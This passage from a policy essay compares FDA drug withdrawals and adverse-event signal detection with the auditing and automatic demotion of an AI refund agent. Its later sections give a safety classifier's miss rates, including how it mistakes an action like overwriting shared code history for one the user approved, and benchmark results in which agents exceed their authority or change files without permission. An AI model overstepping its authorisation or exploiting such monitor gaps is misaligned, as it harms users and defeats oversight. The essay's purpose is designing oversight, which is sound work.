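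The shop also needs a comparison group, which is easier to keep than to rebuild. Once the agent issues every small refund and the refund staff have moved to other jobs, nobody can tell how employees would have handled the same cases. The shop could instead keep sending one randomly chosen refund in ten to an employee. Handling these 20 refunds a week would take 40 minutes and cost $14, and in 17 weeks the shop would have the 340 employee refunds needed to detect an agent with a 4.5% error rate. If disputes rise equally in both groups, the cause is probably a courier or a new kind of fraud, not the agent.

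Unlike the FDA, the shop can order the audit itself instead of relying on an outside company, and it can finish in weeks instead of years. But Bara expects teams under pressure to drop their checks first, so a promise to audit later is unreliable if nobody has time for it now. If the manager cannot find an auditor before granting autonomy, the agent should keep drafting refunds for employees to approve.

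## Why drug withdrawals come late

Auditing an AI agent protects a shop's customers only if the shop acts when the agent fails the audit. The FDA often takes years to withdraw a drug's accelerated approval after a confirmatory trial fails, and it leaves some approvals in place.

If FDA reviewers decide that a drug's risks now outweigh its benefits, the agency usually asks the company to give up the approval, and starts formal proceedings only if the company refuses.

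### Four withdrawals

The table divides four withdrawals into stages. Officials seldom explain a delay, so the causes in the last column are partly a matter of judgement.

| Drug | Stage | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, for breast cancer | Trial results (November 2009) to proposed withdrawal (December 2010) | 13 months | Scientific assessment |
| | Proposal to final decision (November 18, 2011) | 11 months | Procedure |
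| Makena | Advisers' split vote (October 2019) to proposal (October 5, 2020) | 12 months | Scientific doubt |
| | Proposal to final decision (April 6, 2023) | 30 months | Procedure |
| Pepaxto | Trial result (May 7, 2021) to end of U.S. sales (October 22, 2021) | 5.5 months | Scientific assessment |
| | End of sales to proposal (July 7, 2023) | 20.5 months | Reluctance |
| | Proposal to final decision (February 23, 2024) | 7.5 months | Procedure |
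| Zepzelca | Trial result (June 12, 2026) to withdrawal (September 30, 2026) | 3.5 months | Procedure |

The FDA approved Avastin for metastatic breast cancer in February 2008. In one study, the drug had added 5.5 months to the median time before patients' tumours grew or they died, but it had not helped them live longer. *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (Karst, 2011) reports that two confirmatory trials were already running. Those trials found only a small effect on tumour growth and no gain in survival or quality of life, while the drug could cause heart failure, severe bleeding and holes in the stomach or intestines. The FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove breast cancer from the label. Genentech, the manufacturer, then asked for a hearing, and the formal procedure added eleven months without changing the outcome. The hearing took two days in June 2011, and the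 advisers voted against the company again, 6 to 0 (*FDA Revokes Breast Cancer Indication for Avastin (bevacizumab)*, 2011).

Some specialists still disagreed, and in July 2011 a panel from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of leading cancer centres, voted to keep supporting Avastin for breast cancer, according to *FDA Removes Breast Cancer Indication From Avastin*. Doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer because it remained approved for other cancers. California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* reports that Medicare planned to keep paying for this use, which cost about $88,000 a year.

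The evidence on Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, was harder to interpret. The FDA approved the drug in February 2011 based on one trial that found fewer premature births. In 2019 a confirmatory trial with nearly four times as many women found no reduction in premature births and no improvement in babies' health. The FDA's advisers favoured withdrawal by only 9 votes to 7, and the agency took another year to propose it, according to BioPharma Dive.

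Arranging a three-day hearing then took two years. The company requested one within nine days of the proposal, but the FDA took ten months to grant the request, and preparations took another 14 months. These included resolving disputes over documents, drafting questions and recruiting advisers with the right expertise (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*).

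Covis, which had bought Makena's previous owner, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. It proposed keeping the drug on sale for a high-risk group while it ran another trial, and pointed to an apparent benefit among 87 women in the failed one. FDA staff found no benefit in any of the subgroups specified in the trial's plan. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during further research. Several said the evidence did not prove that the drug was useless, but one of them, Dr. Ellenberg, answered the argument from unmet need by saying, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." After deciding to withdraw the drug, the FDA also refused Covis's request for a delay. The agency had earlier withdrawn approval for only one of Avastin's uses, and according to Fortune (2023), it had never before forced a drug with accelerated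 approval off the market.

### The expedited procedure

In December 2022 Congress replaced such hearings with the current expedited procedure, which gives the company a written appeal and a meeting. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) describes its first use, against Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The FDA took 231 days, far fewer than for Makena, but it had already consulted its advisers and did not have to convene them again. It took 144 of those days to reach a decision after meeting the company, because the law set no deadline.

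Part of the delay came before the formal proceedings. Pepaxto received accelerated approval in February 2021. Ten weeks later, trial results showed that patients on Pepaxto lived a median of 19.7 months, compared with 25.0 months for those on another drug. The difference could have been due to chance (hazard ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.44), but it persisted with longer follow-up. In July the FDA restricted trials of Pepaxto and warned doctors. In October the manufacturer, Oncopeptides, stopped selling the drug in the United States at the FDA's request and asked the agency to withdraw the approval.

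Oncopeptides changed its mind about withdrawing Pepaxto in January 2022. It had reassessed 29 patients in the comparison group whose disease had seemed to worsen without confirmation, and now counted them as having got worse. According to FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide)* (2024), the drug's apparent effect on how long patients went without their cancer worsening was not statistically significant before the reassessment (p = 0.064) but was afterward (p = 0.032). Survival still looked worse with Pepaxto. Peter Marks, who decided the appeal, held that analyses chosen after seeing the data could only suggest ideas for another trial.

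The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 2 against Pepaxto in September 2022, but the agency waited nine more months to propose withdrawal. It may have wanted to use the new procedure, or felt little urgency because U.S. patients could no longer buy the drug. The approval ended nearly three years after the trial failed, but the drug was on sale for less than six months of that time. OncLive reports that the European authorisation stayed in force.

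Zepzelca, a treatment for small cell lung cancer, lost its approval for previously treated patients much faster. In the LAGOON trial, patients who took it alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy. Its manufacturer, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced the result on June 12, 2026 and said in August that it would ask the FDA to remove that use from the label. The agency withdrew the approval on September 30, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026).

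Jazz had less to lose than Oncopeptides, because Zepzelca kept a separate approval as a maintenance treatment for the same cancer. The withdrawal was also fast only if measured from the LAGOON trial. The FDA had approved the drug in June 2020, and an earlier trial of a lower dose combined with another drug had failed that December, so Fierce Pharma's *In latest twist in Zepzelca saga* described the approval as "once again" in jeopardy.

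### When companies agree to withdraw

Most withdrawals are voluntary. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), in *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials*, identified 18 cancer uses with accelerated approval whose confirmatory trials had failed or never been completed. By July 2021, companies had withdrawn 11 of them, and the FDA had revoked only Avastin's use in breast cancer. The other six remained on drug labels.

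When a company consents to a withdrawal, the FDA avoids a hearing, but it may wait a long time for that consent. Gyawali and colleagues found a median gap of 1.6 years between the first news of failure and withdrawal. The longest gap, 3.75 years, was for a voluntary withdrawal. Those figures leave out gefitinib, a lung cancer drug that the FDA restricted years before the manufacturer formally withdrew it. Karst doubts that a withdrawal is truly voluntary when the FDA has requested it. Pressure from the agency seems to matter. Mezher (2021) reports in *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* that four companies gave up cancer uses of their drugs within about ten weeks while the FDA was reviewing approvals with unsuccessful trials.

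Much of the delay in withdrawing a drug comes before the unfavorable evidence arrives. Du and colleagues found that 23 uses of cancer drugs, approved in the U.S. on trials without a comparison group, were withdrawn a mean of 5.0 years after approval (range 1.3 to 10.1). Sixteen had failed their confirmatory trials. Of the others, two had trials that could not recruit enough patients, two had safety problems, and three lacked the required data.

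Starting the confirmatory trial early also speeds withdrawal. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports a median time to withdrawal of 3.81 years when a confirmatory trial was under way at approval and 7.31 years when none was. The sample was small, and the more promising drugs may again have had the earlier trials, but regulators do have to wait for a trial's result before they can act on it.

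### Approvals that outlast failed trials

The FDA made permanent two of the remaining six approvals that Gyawali and colleagues studied. Avastin had not helped patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, live longer or better, but it had delayed the growth of their tumours. Nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer, had failed its required trial in melanoma, but other trials of the drug had succeeded. A rule based only on the required trial would have ended both approvals, although the case for keeping nivolumab was much stronger.

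The other four were "dangling" approvals, a term FDA officials coined in 2021 for accelerated approvals that continue after a trial has failed to confirm a benefit. The Association of Health Care Journalists explains that the FDA may leave such a drug on the market while the company runs another trial, if patients lack good alternatives and there are reasons why the first trial may have missed a benefit.

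Outside advisers can be as reluctant as officials to end an approval. In April 2021 the FDA asked its cancer advisers about six dangling approvals, and they voted to keep four. They voted 7 to 2 to keep the approval of atezolizumab, another immune treatment, for a form of breast cancer, but that approval ended in September.

Leaving one drug's approval in place can also make it harder to withdraw another's. In 2010 the FDA proposed withdrawing midodrine, a blood-pressure drug approved in 1996 whose benefit nobody had confirmed. After receiving a request for a hearing, the agency put off scheduling it and instead asked for public comments on how companies could run the missing trials. Covis later cited midodrine as a precedent for leaving Makena on the market.

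Withdrawal does not necessarily change medical practice either. In May 2021, Gyawali and colleagues checked guidelines for 14 of the failed uses. The guidelines had dropped only three and still recommended Avastin for breast cancer, a decade after the FDA revoked that approval. Medicare uses these guidelines to decide what to cover, so it can keep paying for a use the FDA no longer approves.

### When the problem is safety

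The result of a confirmatory trial has a clear date, but evidence of harm usually accumulates from scattered reports, so it is harder to say when a delay in withdrawing a drug began. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that at least one country withdrew between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the harm to the first withdrawal was six years, and a quarter of the drugs took 15 years or more. Countries also disagreed, and 179 of the drugs were withdrawn in only one.

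The first report of harm from a drug that is later withdrawn looks important only in hindsight, because regulators receive similar reports about drugs that turn out to be safe. The six-year delay between that report and the withdrawal is therefore not a measure of negligence.

There was a much clearer warning about Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck launched in 1999. In March 2000 Merck learned the results of a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients. Among those taking Vioxx, 0.4% had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. The FDA did not add the finding to the label until April 2002.

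A trial of whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel ended the doubt by accident. It did have a placebo group, and about twice as many patients had heart attacks, strokes and similar events on Vioxx as on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, about a week after learning this and four and a half years after the first trial. The doubt was reasonable at the start, but it lasted so long because nobody completed a trial designed to resolve it.

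People still dispute how much harm Vioxx did. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, first estimated that it had caused about 28,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States by 2003, compared with a rival painkiller, Celebrex. In The Lancet in 2005, Graham and colleagues estimated 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease over the drug's time on the market. Merck rejected such estimates. These estimates multiply an increase in risk by millions of users, so using a different trial or comparison drug can change the total by tens of thousands. The withdrawal was also contentious, and in February 2005 FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return, though it never did.

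### If approval had lapsed at once

The effect of faster withdrawal is easier to estimate for accelerated approvals. Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, studied five cancer uses that companies withdrew after failed trials. While approved, these uses accounted for 1,361 of 5,208 treatment starts (26.1%) among eligible patients. The share was 35.5% before publication of the failed trial and 15.7% between publication and withdrawal.

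Doctors seem to respond to bad results before regulators do. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports that Catherine Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern among privately insured patients. Withdrawals came one to 47 months after the failed trials they studied, but use of the drugs had generally begun to fall before then. Use may also have fallen because insurers restricted payment or new treatments replaced the old ones.

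Suppose each approval in Parikh and colleagues' study had lapsed on the day a journal published the failed trial. The percentages for each disease allow a rough estimate of how many treatment starts came after that day. The table omits nivolumab for small cell lung cancer because its withdrawal came before the trial's publication.

| Use | Publication to withdrawal | Treatment starts while approved | Starts after publication |
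|---|---|---|---|
| Atezolizumab, bladder cancer | 36 months | 695 | About 254 |
| Nivolumab, liver cancer | 22 months | 323 | About 80 |
| Pembrolizumab, stomach cancer | 37 months | 101 | About 86 |
| Atezolizumab, breast cancer | 3 months | 113 | About 3 |

About 423 of the 1,361 treatment starts, or 31%, would have come after the lapse. The other 69% came before publication or, for small cell lung cancer, before a withdrawal that publication would not have sped up. Faster trials would therefore probably have spared more patients than faster withdrawals, except in stomach cancer, where the failed trial appeared only eight months after approval.

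The true effect of a lapse could be larger or smaller. Companies often announce results well before a journal publishes them. Atezolizumab's failure in breast cancer was public about a year before its withdrawal, not three months, so a lapse on the day of the announcement would have kept more patients from starting the drug. But all these drugs stayed on sale for other uses, and some doctors would have prescribed them anyway, as they did with Avastin.

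The effect of an immediate lapse would also have varied across the four withdrawals. It would have ended Avastin's approval for breast cancer two years sooner and Makena's more than three years sooner. It would have ended Pepaxto's sales less than six months sooner, although the approval lasted almost three years after the trial failed. For Zepzelca it would have made a difference of 110 days.

Earlier withdrawal would have taken a useful option away from some patients. Gefitinib failed to show a benefit in a broad group of lung cancer patients, but the FDA later approved it for those whose tumours carry a particular mutation. The agency had restricted access within six months of the failed result, and the manufacturer did not formally withdraw the original use for another eight years. Like Mylotarg, which returned at a lower dose, gefitinib was a useful drug approved on the wrong terms.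 Hwang and colleagues point to romidepsin, a lymphoma drug that failed in a mixed group of patients but may help those with certain subtypes. Some patients might also reasonably have preferred Zepzelca alone to chemotherapy. Those who took it in LAGOON did not live longer, but only 35% had serious treatment-related side effects, compared with 64% on chemotherapy.

These cases support letting an approval lapse immediately, with narrow exceptions, rather than leaving all of it in force while a company argues about subgroups. Companies make such arguments whenever a trial fails, and most of the subgroups they propose lack reliable evidence. Gefitinib shows that a regulator can restrict a drug quickly and work out later who should have it.

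### Ending a grant after a failed audit

The shop could make an agent's grant lapse automatically on the day the agent fails an audit. Under the audit described earlier, which allows eight errors in 500 refunds, about 7% of good agents fail by chance and almost all bad ones fail. If 5% of agents are bad, about 44% of those that fail are actually bad. Leaving a failed agent to issue $50 refunds would then cost an expected $13 a day, compared with $11 for demoting it. With $500 refunds, leaving it in place would cost about $211 a day, while demoting it would still cost about $11. An automatic lapse is therefore only slightly better for small refunds but much better for large ones.

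The agent's team may still claim that the agent works well on part of the job, such as refunds for damaged goods. Covis and Oncopeptides wanted their drugs to stay on sale while they tested similar claims. At the Makena hearing, the patient representative said that if she were offered a place in a randomised trial while the drug was on the market, she would find a way to get it. Another adviser feared that after a withdrawal women would be too suspicious of the drug to take part. The shop doesn't have this problem, because a demoted agent can keep drafting refunds for employees to approve, and an auditor can check the drafts for damaged goods separately.

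An immediate lapse also changes who is harmed by a slow appeal. Makena stayed on sale throughout its 30 months of proceedings, so Covis had little reason to hurry and patients bore the risk. If the agent returns to drafting while its team appeals, the team has good reason to produce its evidence quickly, and customers are safe in the meantime.

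## Can an automatic trigger be trusted?

An audit of 500 refunds is strong evidence about an agent, but the shop can run only a few a year. Between audits it relies on triggers, which respond to events that software can count every day, such as disputes, corrections or blocked actions. Drug regulators have monitored similar counts for decades, and researchers have measured how often the resulting alarms are right.

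### How regulators find a signal

A regulator that receives reports of an illness among a drug's users doesn't know how many others took the drug without trouble, so it can't calculate how common the illness is. It can only check whether the illness makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple measure of this using data from Britain's Yellow Card reporting scheme.

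Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 200 concern a new drug:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of liver failure in the two rows:

PRR = (8 ÷ 200) ÷ (998 ÷ 99,800) = 4% ÷ 1% = 4

Evans and colleagues counted a signal when there were at least three cases, the PRR was at least 2 and a statistic called chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Here the expected number of liver failure reports is about two, but there were eight, so chi-squared is about 18. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more about 5% of the time.

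When applied to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most side-effect reports in Britain, the method produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were already known side effects and 13% were probably symptoms of the patients' own diseases. Only the remaining 17%, which needed further evaluation, could have pointed to something new.

### Reports are not risk

The PRR depends partly on how many reports a drug gets for other side effects, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure. A second drug could have the same number of patients and the same eight cases, but also give many people a rash, which adds 1,800 reports. Liver failure would then make up 0.4% of the second drug's reports, and its PRR would be 0.4. Only the first drug would set off an alarm, even though both are equally dangerous to the liver.

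Many people who react to a drug also never report it. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a study of FDA reports, acknowledges that it cannot calculate how often the drugs cause harm because of this under-reporting and the unknown number of users. If doctors reported one in ten cases of every reaction, the PRR would stay the same. The PRR becomes misleading when they report some reactions more readily than others, which publicity can cause. If news coverage tripled the reports of liver failure from 8 to 24 without any more patients falling ill, the new drug's PRR would rise from 4 to 11.

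Publicity about one drug can increase reports about related drugs. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the example of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug withdrawn because it could destroy muscle. The withdrawal may have prompted more reports of the same injury with other statins. The review adds that recent studies have found publicity less important for signal detection than people once thought.

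One drug's reports can also hide another drug's signal, an effect called masking. Suppose an older drug becomes notorious for liver failure, which adds 2,000 such reports to the table's second row. The comparison share rises from 1% to 2.9%, the new drug's PRR falls from 4 to 1.4, and its signal disappears even though nothing about the new drug has changed.

*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured a severe case of masking in the FDA's database. As a check, the researchers chose 34 drugs that should have had no link with the condition, which is the death of bone tissue outside the jaw. Without bias, the drugs' reporting odds ratios (a measure similar to the PRR) would have been about 1, but the median was 0.16. A few other drugs appeared in 58% of all cases, and when the researchers removed the reports naming them, the median rose to 0.38. Masking this severe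 is probably unusual. *Assessing the extent and impact of the masking effect of disproportionality analyses* (2014) concluded that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects seldom-reported reactions.

The shop has a big advantage over a drug regulator because it knows how many refunds its agent has issued. But disputes are still voluntary reports, and a customer who receives $50 by mistake has no reason to complain, so a trigger that counts disputes could miss the errors that cost the shop most. A news story about the shop's AI refunds might also double the number of disputes even if the agent's work hadn't changed. And if the shop flagged any agent whose dispute rate was above the average for all its agents, one terrible agent would raise the average and hide problems with the others. Auditing a random sample of refunds avoids these problems because customers don't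 decide which cases the auditor sees.

### The cost of looking every week

Regulators test thousands of combinations of drugs and reactions. If the drug and reaction are unrelated in 1,000 of these combinations, about 50 will still pass a test at the 5% level. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japanese reports, keeps the three cut-offs from 2001 but adds a correction for these false positives. The correction requires stronger evidence when there are more combinations to test, so that on average no more than about 5% of the flagged combinations are flukes.

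Testing one agent repeatedly has the same effect. A good refund agent with a 5% chance of setting off the 2% trigger in any one week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Pooling all the refunds to date slows this increase but doesn't stop it. If the shop reruns an ordinary 5% test on the growing record, the chance of a false alarm reaches about 14% after five evenly spaced tests and 25% after twenty.

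Sequential tests are designed to account for repeated looks at the data. *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare* (Arnaud, 2017) lists them among the methods proposed for finding drug harms in medical records. The shop could use a simple version if it checked every refund. As before, assume a good agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and a bad one 4.5%. The agent's score starts at 1. Each wrong refund multiplies the score by 4.5, because a bad agent is 4.5 times as likely to make an error, and each correct refund multiplies it by 0.965 (95.5% ÷ 99%). The shop demotes the agent if the score ever reaches 20.

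For a good agent, each refund leaves the score unchanged on average (0.01 × 4.5 + 0.99 × 0.965 ≈ 1). So at most one good agent in twenty will ever reach a score of 20, however often the shop checks. An agent that is bad from the start reaches 20 after a little over 100 refunds on average.

With this test, a good record delays the discovery of a later fault. After a normal week of 200 refunds with two errors, the score is about 0.016. If the agent then goes bad, the score takes more than 200 further refunds to reach 20. The shop can avoid this by never letting the score fall below 1, but it then loses the guarantee, and even a good agent's score will eventually reach 20. For an agent that works indefinitely, the shop has to decide how often it can tolerate a false alarm, whichever test it uses.

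### How often the alarms are right

The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested the PRR on the agency's database, EudraVigilance. The rule required three reports and a PRR whose 95% confidence interval was entirely above 1. Between September 2003 and March 2007, companies had added 405 important side effects to the official information on 191 products. The researchers ran the rule on the old data to see when it would have flagged each side effect.

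The rule would have flagged 217 of the 405 side effects (54%) an average of 2.45 years before the usual methods did. It would have flagged 79 later than the usual methods and missed 109 (27%). It also produced 1,561 alarms that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each side effect it caught early. The researchers recommended using the rule alongside the usual methods, not in place of them.

Precision also tends to fall as a drug gets older. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this partly to the growing number and variety of reports and patients, which make real signals harder to detect. A refund trigger could likewise become less precise as the shop gives its agent new kinds of work.

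Regulators can tolerate low precision because an alarm only starts an investigation. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), staff examined 1,201 potential signals in 2025. They closed 894 (74%) as not valid, kept 99 under observation and were still working on 175. They sent only 33 (2.7%) to the agency's safety committee for assessment.

The committee assessed 60 signals, including 27 from national regulators. It recommended changes to the product information for 26 and found routine monitoring sufficient for 12. Another 21 were unresolved at the end of the year. The remaining signal led to a formal review of the live chikungunya vaccine, after reports of elderly people needing hospital treatment. No product withdrawals were among the listed outcomes.

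A correct alarm can still concern a reaction too minor to justify withdrawing the drug. One of the 26 changes, for example, concerned the cancer drug afatinib, which can make patients' eyelashes grow. The precision that matters for automatic revocation is therefore lower than the share of signals that prove real. By the earlier inequality, even a precision of 14% would justify suspending first only if a bad product's daily harm were more than six times a good product's daily benefit.

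### RotaShield

Regulators sometimes act quickly on a handful of reports. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 given a placebo developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but officials decided to watch for the condition.

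By July 7, 1999, after about 1.5 million vaccine doses, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants, 12 of whom had fallen ill within a week of a dose. But intussusception occurs in about 50 of every 100,000 unvaccinated infants a year, so chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after that many doses. A trigger that compared reports with the expected number would not have fired.

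Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were worried anyway. They knew doctors report only some of the cases they see, and most of the reported cases had followed the first dose. Early records from Minnesota and from a health plan in northern California also suggested a higher rate after vaccination. On July 16 the CDC recommended postponing use of the vaccine while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October.

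The alarm was justified. CDC researchers compared 429 infants with intussusception to 1,763 without it and found that the risk was about 22 times the usual level three to 14 days after the first dose. They estimated that the vaccine caused one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Experts who later reviewed all the evidence put the figure at about one in 10,000.

People still argue about whether the withdrawal did more good than harm. At one case of intussusception per 10,000 infants, vaccinating the roughly four million born in the United States each year would have caused about 400 cases, most of them treatable. Rotavirus hospitalized roughly 50,000 American children a year and killed about half a million children a year in poorer countries. The next rotavirus vaccine did not reach the American market until 2006, after trials with more than 60,000 infants to rule out the same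 harm.

Critics say the delay led to hundreds of thousands of deaths abroad. That figure holds only if poor countries would have bought and delivered RotaShield quickly, and if their governments would have accepted a vaccine the United States had rejected. The later vaccines took years to reach many of those countries, so the number of deaths was probably well below the highest estimates, but the deaths could still have far outweighed the harm avoided.

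### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of blood clots among more than 6.8 million doses. The patients were all women aged 18 to 48, and one had died. They had clots in the veins that drain the brain and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. European regulators had already linked this rare combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way.

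A search during the pause brought the total to 15 cases, all in women, with three deaths. The risk was about seven per million doses for women under 50 and about one per million for older women. The agencies concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks and lifted the pause on April 23, adding a warning to the label. By the spring of 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, and in May the FDA restricted the vaccine mostly to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

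The pause gave officials time to tell doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. Patients also had good alternatives, since Johnson & Johnson had supplied less than 5% of the doses given in the United States by then. The pause may have hurt public confidence, but this is disputed. The number of Americans vaccinated each day peaked in mid-April and then fell, and some critics blamed the pause. But many of the most eager people had already been vaccinated, so the number would have fallen at some point anyway. Surveys found that trust dropped mainly in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

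Six reports were persuasive because this kind of clot, combined with low platelets, almost never occurs by chance. Officials needed other evidence to interpret the fifteen reports about RotaShield, because intussusception is fairly common in infants. An automatic trigger could have handled the clots reasonably well, but one based only on the number of reports would have missed the problem with RotaShield.

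### One block in 500 actions

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's classifier. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions that Anthropic took from its own routine work and counted as harmless. The 17% miss rate mentioned earlier came from only 52 overreaching actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

These rates reflect a choice about which errors to accept. The classifier's quick first stage, used alone, would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The slower second stage removes about 95% of those false alarms but also lets more of the overreaching actions through.

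If a single block revoked Claude's authority and ended the job, even a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action would stop 87% of harmless 500-action jobs, assuming errors were independent (1 − 0.996^500). Half of all such jobs would be stopped within the first 173 actions. Anthropic avoids this by letting Claude continue after a block, usually by another route, so a false alarm leads to one retry.

Auto mode takes the decision away from the classifier only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier's errors are not independent. If it mistakes the company's own storage for an outsider's, it is likely to block Claude's next attempt to save a file there too. It will therefore wrongly block three harmless actions in a row much more often than if its errors were independent, when this would happen in about one in 31,000 jobs of 500 actions each.

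Suppose the overall rate of false blocks is still 0.4%, but each false block has a 50% chance of leading straight to another. False blocks then come in runs that average two, and a 500-action job has about one run.

| Rule | Harmless jobs stopped if errors are independent | Harmless jobs stopped if errors cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one block | 87% | 63% |
| Stop after three blocks in a row | 0.003% | 22% |

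The rule of three is still much better than stopping at once, but it is much less safe than the calculation that assumes independence suggests. The session limit has a different flaw, because it ignores how much work the session involves. A harmless session of 500 actions would get about two blocks, but one of 5,000 would get about 20 and have a roughly even chance of being stopped.

Misses also cluster. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for Claude to overwrite the code's shared history. Three such attempts would all get past the classifier 0.5% of the time if its errors were independent, but closer to 17% of the time if it misreads the same request in the same way each time.

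### When real overreach is rare

How likely a block is to be correct also depends on how often the agent oversteps. The best recent measurements come from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina built the benchmark by expanding 44 documented cases of overreach into 286 tasks. For each task, they recorded what the user had asked for, what would count as finishing it and which actions the user had not authorised.

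The 19.2% rate is per task, on tasks designed to tempt the agent, whereas auto mode's error rates are per action. To combine them, suppose that each task takes 20 actions, that an agent oversteps at most once per task, and that the classifier would do as well on these tasks as it did in Anthropic's tests.

| Share of tasks in which the agent oversteps | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|
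| 26.6% (the worst combination tested) | 74% |
| 19.2% (the average) | 67% |
| 10.5% (the best combination tested) | 52% |
| 2% | 17% |
| 0.2% | 2% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. On the benchmark's tempting tasks, most of its blocks would be correct. But if the shop's agent overstepped in only one ordinary task in 500, 49 out of 50 blocks would be wrong. So a trigger that performs well in a demonstration of staged misbehaviour may be nearly useless for deciding whether to demote a mostly reliable agent. The classifier would still be worth having in the last row, because wrongly blocking one action does little harm.

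An agent's record also depends on the kind of work it is given. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and software. In 24.3% of the 720 pairings of task and combination, the agent overstepped at least once in the three runs. If each run had carried an independent 19.2% risk, the figure would have been about 47%. Evidently, some tasks repeatedly lead agents to overstep and others hardly ever do. If the shop began sending its agent more of the first kind, the agent's record would get worse even though the agent had not changed, and a trigger could not distinguish this from a change in the agent.

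The number of alarms also depends on what the organisation chooses to count. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. On system tasks, they altered the working environment without permission in up to 53% of runs and created test or draft scripts nobody had requested in up to 79%. A trigger that demoted an agent for creating an extra file would be literally accurate, but it would demote nearly every agent for something most users would merely find untidy.

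### Forbidden acts and drifting averages

Software can detect some violations by comparing what the agent attempts with a fixed rule, without estimating a rate or guessing what anyone intended. For example, the shop's agent might try to refund more than the customer paid, refund the same order twice or delete customer records. A good agent should almost never do these things, so one or two cases are strong evidence of a problem, as with the brain clots. The software should block the act and remove the agent's access to that tool at once, and a person should then find out what happened.

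Triggers of this kind should detect the overstepping itself, not its cause or consequences. In matched tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%), so a trigger that detected only attacks would miss much of the overstepping. More than a third of the overstepping occurred in tasks where it caused no direct harm to safety or privacy, and a trigger based on damage or complaints would probably miss those cases. The shop also can't rely on the agent to ask first. In 68% of the runs where an agent both overstepped and consulted the user, it didn't ask until after it had overstepped.

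The list of forbidden acts has to be short and exact. If the shop sometimes adds $5 to a refund as an apology, an agent that follows this policy will be punished under a rule against refunding more than the customer paid. A vague rule, such as one against "inappropriate" refunds, needs a classifier to interpret it, which brings back the false alarms. A block from a classifier is a good reason to stop the individual action, and someone should read the log if the blocks continue, but a single block is a poor reason to demote the agent.

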